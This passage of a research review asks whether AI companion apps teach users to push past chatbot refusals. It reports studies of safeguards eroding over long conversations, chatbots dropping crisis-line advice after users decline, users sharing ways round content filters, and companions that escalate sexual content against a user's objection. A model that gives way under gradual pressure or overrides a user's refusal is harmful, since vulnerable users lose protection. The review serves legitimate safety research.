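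The two judges ranked the models in almost the same order but disagreed on the size of the differences. The main judge gave the most encouraging model about seven times the overall score of the least encouraging one. The second judge, GPT-5.2, put the ratio at 2.4 because it rarely gave a 0, even in ordinary conversations. The main judge's scores rose clearly above the control under all three kinds of escalation for six models, but GPT-5.2's did so for only four. The main judge was also the same Claude model that played the user, which could have favoured the Claude models, but GPT-5.2 ranked them much the same, which is reassuring.

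Conversations with Grok or Gemini in this test worked rather like shaping. The user makes a small move, the model accepts it, and the next move starts from there. In a single longer trial of 36 turns, the older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved". The test involved no affection meter, so gradual escalation could still work for a companion user who switched to one of these assistants. The same approach would mostly fail with Claude. The habit's survival may therefore depend a good deal on which assistant the user tries next.

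### Users who decline help

A safeguard can also weaken when the user asks for nothing forbidden. Chatbots commonly respond to talk of suicide by recommending a crisis line, a doctor or a trusted person. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what happens when users decline. In each of 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then politely declined each recommendation up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

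The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through 0.01 of the ten refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all 17, 27.4% of conversations still included a recommendation after the tenth refusal.

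The models almost always gave the recommendation their makers had built in at first, but dropped it because the user didn't want it. The user tried no jailbreak, disguised nothing, and often said only that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave crisis numbers at first, then answered a refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." To a user who only wanted to keep talking, the change could feel like a reward for saying no.

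Dropping the recommendation may not always be a failure. Repeating the same phone number ten times would not be much help, and Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. In the same reply, Claude Opus 5 also asked about the user's safety, as the Claude models did in nearly every reply after a refusal. The most persistent chatbot, Gemini 3.7 Flash, rarely asked about safety once the subject had changed. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

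Two other findings are more worrying. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, as companions do. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. In OpenAI's two product lines, persistence in recommending it fell by about half. Newer versions therefore don't maintain every safeguard for longer, though developers may have decided that repeating this advice annoys people or does little good.

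### What developers report

OpenAI's 2025 admission about long interactions comes from *Helping people when they need it most*, which gives an example. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Developers can change this kind of behaviour quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult tests. The score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that replies that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common across several mental health topics. These figures show improvement in sensitive conversations generally, but not necessarily in long ones.

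The 2026 update on recognising context does cover long conversations. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others, but it does not give the rates themselves. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a persistent user would be much more likely to get an unsafe response in the first case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes a mental health test with simulated adversarial users, so the company now checks for at least some kinds of persistence before a release.

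Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports rates from tests with single messages and with longer conversations. In the longer tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. A conversation passes only if every reply is appropriate.

| Test | Model without a system prompt | Model on claude.ai |
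|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversation | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, single message | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversation | 84% | 100% |

The gap between 99.3% and 60% is only an indirect measure of erosion. Conversations offer more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being safe, a model would get through ten without a failure only about 93% of the time. The simulated user also makes the conversations harder, and the two tests use different standards. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way. But when Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts, they found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", though they did not consider this pervasive.

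The difference between the columns may matter more to users. The same model did far better on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Other companies can build products on the model without those instructions, and persistence may work more often for their users.

### Where models hold firm

Anthropic's model passed every multi-turn child-safety conversation on claude.ai. Without the system prompt, it still reliably refused clearly adversarial requests about child sexual abuse, but it sometimes gave too much detail when a conversation was framed as academic or protective. In several other areas, it complied more than the reviewers wanted but refused the most dangerous steps. Larsen found that small models consistently refused requests about self-harm. Together, these results suggest that persistence is least effective where the harm is obvious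 and developers have trained hardest against it.

No company's models held firm on everything. The Claude models resisted relationships best in CoMPASS, yet newer Claude models stopped recommending outside help soonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way in nearly all the medication conversations, but Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help. Grok 4.3 did best on medication, while older Grok models did worst in CoMPASS. The model versions differ, so some of this variation may reflect changes over time. Still, a user who gets a model to give way on one subject has probably learned little about how it will respond on another.

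None of these tests focused on the request companion users seem most likely to repeat, a sexual scene between adults. Perhaps the nearest evidence is *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose topics include sexual content. Repeated follow-up questions made several Llama models' answers on that topic markedly worse, while answers to harmless questions were generally stable. That resembles the breakdown of Grok's teen companion, but it is weak evidence of how long a leading assistant would keep refusing an adult who persisted.

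## Who tries to get round refusals, and why

Trying to get round a refusal is fairly common among people who use general chatbots, and curiosity, fun and wanting the answer seem to explain much of it. However, refusals are rare, and most don't lead to a visible second attempt. The surveys and chat logs don't record whether the same people use unlock mechanics on companion apps, so they can't show whether companions increase this behaviour.

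### A survey of British chatbot users

The most useful figures come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week. They invited these regular users to a longer survey and received 906 usable responses.

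The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task". It then asked people who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it "output something it intentionally refused to at first". The questions don't use the word "jailbreaking", which is sensible because many people who do this wouldn't call it that.

| Answer | People | Share of the 834 with a reported answer | Share of the 351 who had met a refusal |
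|---|---|---|---|
| Never met a refusal | 483 | 58% | – |
| Met a refusal, never tried to get round one | 107 | 13% | 30% |
| Tried once | 114 | 14% | 32% |
| Tried several times | 117 | 14% | 33% |
| Met a refusal, no clear answer on trying | 13 | 2% | 4% |

In total, 231 people had tried to get round a refusal. That is 28% of those with a reported answer, about 25% of all 906 participants, and about two thirds of those who had met a refusal.

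These figures count anyone who reworded a request even once, so they cover much more than deliberate trickery. One participant said the chatbot had misread the request: "I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book that included a gory scene. Some of the reported refusals may not have been refusals, since 47 people said they noticed them because the chatbot gave an error. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description than jailbreaking.

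The three main motives among the 231 people who had tried to get round refusals were exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). Just over half of this group chose each one, which is 13% to 14% of all 906 participants. People could choose more than one.

Curiosity and blocked requests can therefore explain a good deal of jailbreaking without AI companions being involved. A learned habit could still play a part. Someone who wants a particular answer may keep asking because that has worked before, and would still tick "to obtain desired information". The survey offered no option for habit, and people may not recognise one in themselves.

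### Which users try

Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried to get round a refusal. In the whole sample, 168 of the 520 men (32%) had done so, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). Grosse and Ebert don't report how many men and women had met a refusal, so the difference may simply be that men ask for more things that chatbots decline.

Very new and very long-term users were both more likely to have tried to get round a refusal than the people in between. The high rate among long-term users would fit the idea that people learn to push limits through practice. It would also fit selection, because people who like testing technology were probably among the first to try ChatGPT. A third explanation is that the survey asked whether people had *ever* tried, and long-term users have had more time to encounter a refusal.

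The high rate among new users is harder to explain as learned behaviour. The survey asked when people first used a chatbot of any kind, so few new users are likely to have spent months practising on a companion app. More likely, they were finding out what a new product would do.

These patterns are all tentative. People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried to get round refusals, but when the researchers put such characteristics into a single statistical model, none reliably predicted who would try.

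The survey also cannot test the claim about companions, because it included no questions about them. Participants could name other chatbots they used, but the products that Grosse and Ebert mention are general assistants and language models. Motives for using chatbots included entertainment and help with social interactions, but neither shows that a participant used a companion.

Companions could have a strong effect and still barely change the overall share of users who have tried to get round a refusal. Suppose 10% of regular chatbot users had a companion with an unlock mechanic, and this doubled their chance of having tried to get round another model's refusal, from 25% to 50%. The share for all users would rise only from 25% to 27.5%. Researchers would have to compare users with and without such companions to detect the effect.

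### How often models refuse

Most people rarely ask a general assistant for anything it refuses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of chat logs, both also used by Kireyev. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat.

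Kireyev reports higher refusal rates, from 2% to 6% for three OpenAI models in ordinary WildChat traffic and as high as 22% in LMSYS, for one Llama 2 model. To find refusals, Liu and colleagues grouped similar replies and looked for groups that consisted of refusals, whereas Kireyev had an AI judge label each reply and also counted cases where the model said it lacked the ability.

Newer models don't seem to refuse much more often. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three recent open models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 WildChat prompts. WildChat's publishers had removed toxic prompts from this version of the dataset, so the refusal rate for all the requests people send could be higher.

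These averages hide large differences between requests. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat, of which 43.5% were explicit, meaning they contained sexual, fetish or body-humour content. Models refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 1.9% of the others, so most explicit requests still got an answer.

The logs help explain why 58% of the regular users in the British survey said they had never been refused. If 1% of replies were refusals, distributed at random, a user would have a 42% chance of being refused at least once within 55 replies. Many weekly users must have received more replies than that within months. Either refusals go mostly to a minority of people who ask for sensitive things, or many people forget them.

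This means that if companions did teach users to keep pushing after a refusal, most users would rarely have occasion to show that habit with other AI models, and would have few chances to unlearn it.

### What people do after a refusal

Most conversations end after the model refuses the user's first message. The 13 groups of conversations in Kireyev's main comparison include about 22,200 such refusals, and users sent another message after 3,046 of them, or 14%. An AI judge sorted the follow-ups that contained text, along with a sample of follow-ups that users sent after the model had complied.

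| What the user's next message does | After a refusal | After the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates or tries a jailbreak | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The first row looks odd because people also routinely refine a request after a good answer. The second row is more informative, because jailbreaks and escalation were three times as common after a refusal, but only about one refusal in ten led to a visible retry or escalation in the same conversation. All of these users had opened with a message that moderation software scored as at least slightly risky, so the figure for ordinary requests may differ.

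Kireyev's figure of one in ten is a share of refusals, whereas the survey found that two thirds of people who had met a refusal had tried to get round one. Both could be right, because someone who pressed on after only one of ten refusals would count in the survey as having tried. People may also try again in a new conversation, which Kireyev's count leaves out.

Deshmukh and colleagues linked story prompts with similar wording, even across conversations, and found that 94% of the revised prompts were in a different conversation from the version they most resembled. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. Resending was about twice as common after a refusal, though most users did something else.

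Resending a refused request worked about 36% of the time for the average user. Among people who tried both ways, it worked more often in a new conversation (28%) than in the same one (7%). This would teach users to start a new conversation, a different habit from wearing down a reluctant character over a long one.

Persistence isn't always a reaction to refusal. Users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories revised their explicit prompts more, even when the model hadn't refused anything. They may just have wanted many versions of the same scene.

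In 83% of the groups of linked prompts that included a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt, before any refusal in that group. Deshmukh and colleagues take this to mean that people usually start with jailbreaking. If so, they must have got the idea earlier, perhaps from previous chats, an online forum or another product. A companion app could be the source, but copying is a simpler explanation in some cases. One jailbreak text in Kireyev's logs still includes the note "I found it from GitHub" from whoever passed it on.

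Liu and colleagues found that messages praising the model tended to come after slightly more toxic requests. In the LMSYS conversations, some people trying to jailbreak a model praised it when it gave in, to get it to continue. This resembles complimenting a companion to raise its score, but the conversations date from 2023, two years before Ani's launch.

### Students who met ChatGPT's limits

In *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (2025), Ammari, Chen and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from 36 American undergraduates, who had donated their whole ChatGPT histories. In about 7% of the coded messages, ChatGPT stated a limitation. Most of these limitations seem to have been about ability, such as being unable to browse the web, rather than safety.

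Some students reworded their request after a refusal. One student, practising for an interview, asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a useful outline. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book. When ChatGPT said it couldn't see images, the student insulted it and left.

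The first student learned that rewording a request can get past "I can't", a lesson that is harmless and often correct. But users may not distinguish between a model that is unable to help and one whose maker wants it to decline. If they don't, ordinary use of an assistant could teach them to question refusals, just as a companion might.

A third student came closer to showing a learned habit. In a 141-turn session, the student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times under pressure. About a hundred turns later, the student did the same with a mistake in a file name, writing "ur wrong" and resubmitting the line three times, but ChatGPT didn't change its answer. Ammari and colleagues point out that the student already had evidence that insisting worked.

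That sequence fits reinforcement followed by a short burst of retries. But the evidence is one student using one product in one session, and the student was disputing facts, not a refusal. The student may also have sincerely believed both answers.

The same logs give conflicting results on whether limitations discourage use. Students sent fewer messages in the week after ChatGPT stated more limitations. But in a separate analysis, students who encountered more limitations kept using ChatGPT for longer. The second result is fragile because the statistical model had 23 predictors for only 36 students.

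### How refusals feel to users

People might try again after a refusal partly because they find refusals unsatisfying. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI system's replies to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, the system never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and either gave a reason for its refusals or didn't. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

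Nahar and colleagues found that giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals, but only when refusals were infrequent. An assistant that often refuses might therefore frustrate users however well it explains itself. But the study measured satisfaction, not whether people tried again. The refusals were also due to missing or conflicting information, so the results may not apply to someone who was refused a sexual scene.

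Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals that mattered more to the people involved. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal.

One man was furious when ChatGPT wouldn't discuss something, because he thought of it as a friend that was "supposed to talk to me about everything". He got this idea from newspaper articles and people he knew. Later he decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him elsewhere for help. His case suggests that people can come to expect an AI never to refuse, even if no companion app has taught them to expect this, and that the expectation can change.

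Another user, who managed a disability with the help of chatbots, compared Replika's gentler wording, in which it says it is still learning about a topic, with the refusals she had met in other chatbots. She was using what she knew of one product to judge another, which makes some form of carry-over more believable. But she carried over a view about how an AI should refuse, not a habit of resisting refusals.

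A third user moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. Tang and colleagues left out romantic and sexual role-play, so their study can't show whether users who want it react in the same ways.

### Why logs from one product are not enough

In ChatGPT's logs, the user who moved to Gemini would look like someone who had given up. So would a user who substituted a companion app for ChatGPT after a refusal. The drop in further messages that Kireyev measured could include many users who had switched to another service.

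Logs from a single assistant also can't show where a habit came from. If three people begin their first ChatGPT conversation with a jailbreak, their logs could be identical even though one learned to push limits on a companion app, one copied the text from a forum and one is just curious. A companion app's logs may show someone getting round its filters, but not what that person does next on ChatGPT.

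Even following one person within a single product can be difficult. LMSYS has no user identifiers. WildChat includes scrambled internet addresses, but Deshmukh and colleagues found that one person may appear under several, so they had to guess which addresses belonged to the same person.

To test carry-over, researchers would need linked records from the same people:

- their assistant chats from before and after they started using the companion, including new conversations that they opened after a refusal
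- their companion chats, with the dates of any refusals, score changes and unlocks
- the same records from people whose companion has no unlock mechanic

Data donation could provide this. Ammari and colleagues paid students $10 each for their ChatGPT histories, and a similar study could ask for companion histories too, though people may be less willing to share those. The main difficulty would be that refusals are scarce. At one refusal per hundred replies, 10,536 replies would contain only about 105, or roughly three per student in just over a year. That is too few to tell whether any one person has become more persistent.

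Recruiting people who often write explicit stories would help, because models refuse requests for such stories much more often. Refusals that have nothing to do with sex are still the better test, but they are so rare that the study would need many more people.

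## What companion users report about habit, escalation and filters

Many companion users say they open the app out of habit, which is different from habitually pressing an AI after it declines a request. Some also look for ways round the filters on companion apps, mostly where a company blocks sexual or violent content. No published study appears to link this to a mechanic that unlocks explicit behaviour.

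### What compulsive users blame

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who called themselves addicted to chatbots. Three people coded 334 relevant posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Of these, 197 described symptoms. In 109, the chatbot dominated the user's thoughts or behaviour, in 63 it got in the way of other parts of life, and in 45 the user had tried to cut down and failed.

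"Addiction" is the users' own word, not a diagnosis, and some psychologists doubt that it fits. Shen and colleagues sorted most of the entries into three types:

| Type | Entries | What kept users coming back | Design features that may have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist role-play | 125 | Escape from daily life, time with favourite characters | Customisation, several chats at once |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | An intimate relationship, free therapy, a partner they couldn't hurt | Constant agreement, emotional appeals |
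| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Answers to endless questions | Instant replies |

None of these features is a level, a score or an unlock. Shen and colleagues' main explanation is that chatbots give people exactly what they want with very little effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. An unlock mechanic instead makes users work or wait. If ease makes people use apps compulsively, the most compulsive apps may give them little practice at overcoming a chatbot's reluctance. The learning experiments also suggest that someone used to getting their way every time should give up fairly quickly when an assistant refuses.

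That doesn't rule out an effect of levels. People often can't tell which rewards have shaped their behaviour, and someone who writes that they are in love with a character may not think to mention the points.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between people and AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts. The model then labelled the role the companion played in each exchange and any signs of addiction. When human annotators checked a sample, the model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate.

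Companions acted as friends in 36% of the exchanges and as romantic partners in 31%. In 38% of the exchanges with romantic partners, the user relied on the companion to change their mood. But disruption to the user's life was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic partners. If romantic or sexual rewards were the main cause of compulsive use, one would expect romantic partners to have the highest rate of disruption too.

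However, Agarwal and colleagues set a low threshold for signs of addiction. They counted two signs in one user who sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. They also compared roles rather than app features, so they can't say whether levels matter, even though 62% of the posts came from a forum about Replika, which has levels.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* covers 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, a platform where users write their own characters and share them. In 830 of them, people discussed being addicted. Some shared screenshots of more than 19 hours of use in a day. One user said the characters treated them as they had always wanted "without much prompting at all from me", which again suggests that ease was the attraction. The researchers found many of these posts by searching for the word "addict", so the number doesn't measure how common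 the problem is.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) covers 3,292 Reddit posts by people who described a romance with an AI. Users asked about Replika's levelling system alongside other technical matters, such as its language filter. The study does not report that levels made anyone use the app compulsively. These studies link compulsive use to attachment, loneliness, role-play and ease, but do not test the effect of levels.

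### Who escalates

In research on addiction, tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect. Shen and colleagues did not find its usual form, in which people need to spend more and more time. Instead, users more often broadened their use, by opening more conversations at once or relying on chatbots for more kinds of task and support. This is slightly closer to carry-over than longer hours would be, because a model might refuse some of the new uses, but it doesn't show that users argue with refusals.

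Agarwal and colleagues measured tolerance under the label "attachment to chatbot", which they found in 15% of exchanges with romantic partners. This figure is a poor measure of escalation because someone can be strongly attached without needing more over time.

A few accounts describe sexual content escalating. Of Shen and colleagues' 334 entries, 23 involved compulsive sexual use. One person grew frustrated with Character.AI's filter, moved to an app without one, and said that their use soon got out of control. The escalation came after the move, when the person no longer had a filter to try to get past.

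Often the companion escalates first. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in a relationship with an AI, and on parts of the chats that 13 of them shared. One man set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion got into his bed. One woman's companion turned every topic into something sexual. She told it she disliked this and they argued, but its behaviour didn't change.

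These users did not need to push their AI's limits. The man got more intimacy than he had asked for, and the woman was saying no to the AI. She might have learned that an AI ignores a user's refusals, but that is different from learning that a user can overcome an AI's refusals.

Chang and colleagues mention a pattern in earlier research that fits the claim better. When testers asked companion systems for intimate role-play, the systems often objected to an act and then went along with it. A user who met this repeatedly could reasonably conclude that an AI's objections are part of the performance. This would teach users to ignore refusals more directly than any affection meter, because the reward comes straight after the objection. But these were researchers' tests, so they don't show how often ordinary users meet this behaviour or how they interpret it.

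### Filters that block too much and too little

A filter is software that blocks or removes content a company doesn't allow in conversations. Character.AI has tightened its filters over the past few years. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. The filter sometimes cut off a reply halfway through, which spoiled the story for people absorbed in it.

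Some users asked on Reddit for ways around the filter. Others shared techniques they had tried, or posted the results and received praise. This is the clearest evidence that some companion users deliberately try to defeat a safeguard and teach each other how. The researchers don't report how many users did this, or whether any tried the same techniques on other AI models.

Other users of the same platform complained of unwanted romance. One complimented a character once and immediately received a marriage proposal. Some encountered flirtation in role-plays about family life, and one posted a coercive scene with a warning to other readers. The filter was therefore unreliable, blocking scenes that some adults wanted and letting through material that others found upsetting.

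Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, found similar complaints among young users. They analysed 4,172 introductions on Character.AI's official Discord server, a large chat forum, where half the users gave their age as 13 to 17. They then studied 148 posts by under-18s about the characters they made and the features they wanted.

Many of these complaints had nothing to do with sex. The filter could block a dragon attacking a village, or slapstick such as punching and vomiting. A 13-year-old wanted to be able to punch characters before a warning appeared. Another young user was annoyed that villains would suddenly become moral and refuse to murder anyone. Several asked for a setting to turn the filter off, which is a request to the company, not an attempt to bypass the filter.

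Young users also enjoyed insulting characters, provoking them and trying to make them swear. Blake and colleagues compare this to children deliberately causing disasters in *The Sims*, a life-simulation game. Curiosity and play are therefore plausible motives, as they were for many of the British adults who had tried to get round refusals. Children were testing the limits of games long before companion apps existed, so an unlock mechanic isn't necessary to explain the behaviour.

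However, Blake and colleagues describe one feature that does reward users for outwitting an AI. In 2025 Character.AI released Speakeasy, a mini-game in which the player wins by tricking the AI into saying a particular word it is meant to avoid. That makes it closer to the claim that companions train users to push limits than anything in Ani's leaked scoring rules. Blake and colleagues suggest that such games may help explain why another study found illicit or taboo topics in up to 30% of Character.AI transcripts.

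That link is speculative. Blake and colleagues did not compare people who had played Speakeasy with people who hadn't, and users brought taboo subjects to chatbots without such a game. The rules are also stated openly, so players may treat Speakeasy like any other word game and never think of it when an assistant declines a request. Still, Speakeasy would suit a randomised experiment like the one proposed for unlock mechanics, with an ordinary word game as the comparison.

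### Frustration or training

Users in these studies looked for workarounds when a company had blocked a scene they wanted. Frustration explains this without any training by the app, which is a problem for the claim that companion apps train users to push limits. Chang and colleagues also found that users who deliberately provoked their companions to test their limits typically did so after repeated frustration with unstable or unwanted behaviour.

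Training could still play a part, but through an unreliable filter rather than levels. One user in Chang and colleagues' study had been able to have sex with a companion a month earlier but now couldn't even kiss its neck. On Reddit, some Character.AI users were still posting explicit conversations while others complained that the filter had blocked a cuddle. If the same request only sometimes gets through, users have a reason to try again. Unpredictable rewards of this kind produced persistence in the learning experiments. Praise from other users adds a reward that the company doesn't control.

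If that is right, the most worrying design would be a badly enforced ban, because users can only learn what gets past a patchy filter by trying. An affection meter at least shows them what to do to earn the next stage.

A filter may also change how people understand a refusal. When it cuts off a character who was playing along, the user sees a willing partner interrupted by the company. Someone who thinks of AI this way might also see ChatGPT's refusals as an outside obstacle and have few qualms about getting round them. None of the forum studies tested this, but it would be easy to ask about in a survey.

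The absence of levels from these accounts is only weak evidence that levels have no effect. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* and Blake and colleagues both studied Character.AI, and neither describes an affection meter there, so they could hardly have found workarounds that came from one. People whose app unlocks content on schedule may also post less, because they have less to complain about. A fairer comparison would look at apps with equally strict filters, some with levels and some without, and measure which users try to get round the filters more.

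Timing would help separate the two explanations. Frustrated users should start looking for workarounds as soon as they meet the filter and stop once they get what they want, whereas trained users should keep trying. Reddit posts are a poor source of evidence on timing. In Chang and colleagues' data, 91% of authors posted only once, so there is usually no later post to compare.

### Whether permitted content reduces jailbreaking

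Forum users switch products when a company restricts them, as the substitution explanation would predict. About 26% of the posts in Chang and colleagues' study concerned platform rules and moderation, and the odds of a post being about these topics rose by 36% with each year. People often recommended apps with looser rules. Several quit a particular app, though not AI romance itself, because they couldn't understand the app's policies or reach its staff.

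We can't tell from these posts how many of the same people also tried to jailbreak an assistant, but at least one person in Shen and colleagues' study did. This user wrote explicit stories with ChatGPT and, helped by a technical background, had spent a lot of time studying how to get past its safeguards. The user liked having a realistic simulated world in which they could change anything. A companion app that allows sexual content but offers a weaker model or less control might be a poor substitute for someone like this. In the quoted post, the user doesn't mention learning the habit from a companion.

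In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, then began restoring it within weeks. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) describes users grieving on Reddit as if they had lost a partner. Their grief shows how much the feature mattered to them, but not whether they turned to other models. The removal was close to a natural experiment. If substitution is right, Replika users should have tried to get explicit content from other models more often while the feature was missing, and less often after it returned. No published study appears to have measured this.

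Adult modes in general assistants would be a more direct test. Grok already has a "spicy" mode. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, but the company postponed the launch. By contrast, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s took effect in November 2025.

There appears to be no published evidence on whether an adult mode reduces or increases attempts to get round other refusals. It could plausibly do both. Adults who only wanted a sexual scene would no longer need to jailbreak the model, while others might take the new permission as a sign that the remaining limits are negotiable. Teenagers would still be shut out, and some might try harder if they knew the model could produce what they wanted.

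A company that launched an adult mode could test whether it makes users push limits more by counting how often they retry after sexual and non-sexual refusals, before and after the launch. If it released the mode in one country first, it could compare users there with users elsewhere. This would be better than comparing people who turn the mode on with people who don't, because those who turn it on may already be more likely to push limits.

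The line between companions and assistants is also less clear than the claim implies. Of the 16 young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, six had their relationship with a general model (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). If someone learns to press ChatGPT for affection and later presses it for something else, the habit has spread from one kind of request to another within the same product. That may happen more easily than carry-over to a different model, because only the request changes.

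### What forum posts miss

Forums can give a misleading picture of how much sexual content matters to companion users. Fabes collected 5,504 posts from companion communities on Reddit and had three language models code each one. Of the 970 posts mainly about the user's relationship with their own companion, 73 (under 8%) focused on sex, while companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%.

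Fabes accepts that the figure measures what people post about rather than what they do, so it doesn't show that few people use companions for sex. Each post could have only one main topic, so a post about companionship that also described erotic role-play counted as companionship. A complaint about a sexual filter might have counted as a technical post, because that category included company policy, and the 970 excluded technical posts. Some forums also ban explicit material, and many people would rather not discuss their sex lives with strangers.

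Chang and colleagues' sample may lean the other way. Five forums supplied 94% of their posts, and one was specifically for explicit use of Character.AI. People there are more likely than most to have run into a filter and to care about it. Neither study can therefore show what share of companion users want explicit content, let alone what share try to get round a refusal.

People who post are also not typical users. They are more likely to post about getting around a filter, which may win them approval, than about accepting a refusal and closing the app. This makes workarounds look more common than they are. However, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* used Reddit data that left out deleted posts, so it would miss any advice that users reconsidered and deleted.

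## What rules on loot boxes and companion rewards have done

None of the main loot-box rules has produced a clear before-and-after test of players' behaviour, partly because many companies ignored the rules. A California bill had a clause restricting unpredictable rewards in AI companions, but legislators removed it about five weeks before the bill became law.

### Belgium's ban

In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission announced that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a licence. The decision depended on whether a loot box met the legal definition of a game of chance, so the commission did not have to prove that loot boxes cause gambling problems.

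In *Breaking Ban*, Xiao (2023) tested whether companies had obeyed Belgium's ban on loot boxes. Of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium, 82 still made money from random rewards, as did 80.2% of the games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Xiao had registered three predictions about how common loot boxes would be. The results confirmed none of them, according to *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, a summary by the study's reviewers. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings.

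MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* reports that Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium in response to the ban. But GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds that Belgium's loot box ban isn't being enforced* reports that players could easily get round the measures companies took to comply. It also quotes Xiao's warning that the policy gave parents and others "a false sense of security".

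Xiao's study counted games, so it can't show whether Belgians spent less on loot boxes or gambled less. When companies withdrew, researchers could have tested this by comparing Belgian players of those companies' games with players in neighbouring countries, before and after the change.

### Self-regulation and published odds

In 2022 the UK government considered similar evidence and left gambling law unchanged. It accepted that people who buy loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems, but did not accept that research had shown loot boxes cause them. It asked the games industry to improve its protections for children. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published rules and promised in July 2023 that games breaking them would face severe fines and removal from app stores.

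Researchers checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games and found that none asked for explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy loot boxes (Royal Society, 2025). Only 23.5% disclosed in their marketing that they contained loot boxes, and only 8.6% consistently published the odds of each reward. The researchers reported the offending games to Ukie and the government, but neither had taken enforcement action more than half a year later.

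Those percentages aren't whole numbers, so they can't be shares of all 100 games, but they fit 81 games with loot boxes, of which 19 disclosed them in marketing and seven published the odds. If that is right, loot boxes were about as common in top iPhone games in the UK, where they are legal, as in Belgium, where they are banned. The two studies covered different years, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the ban had much effect on mobile games.

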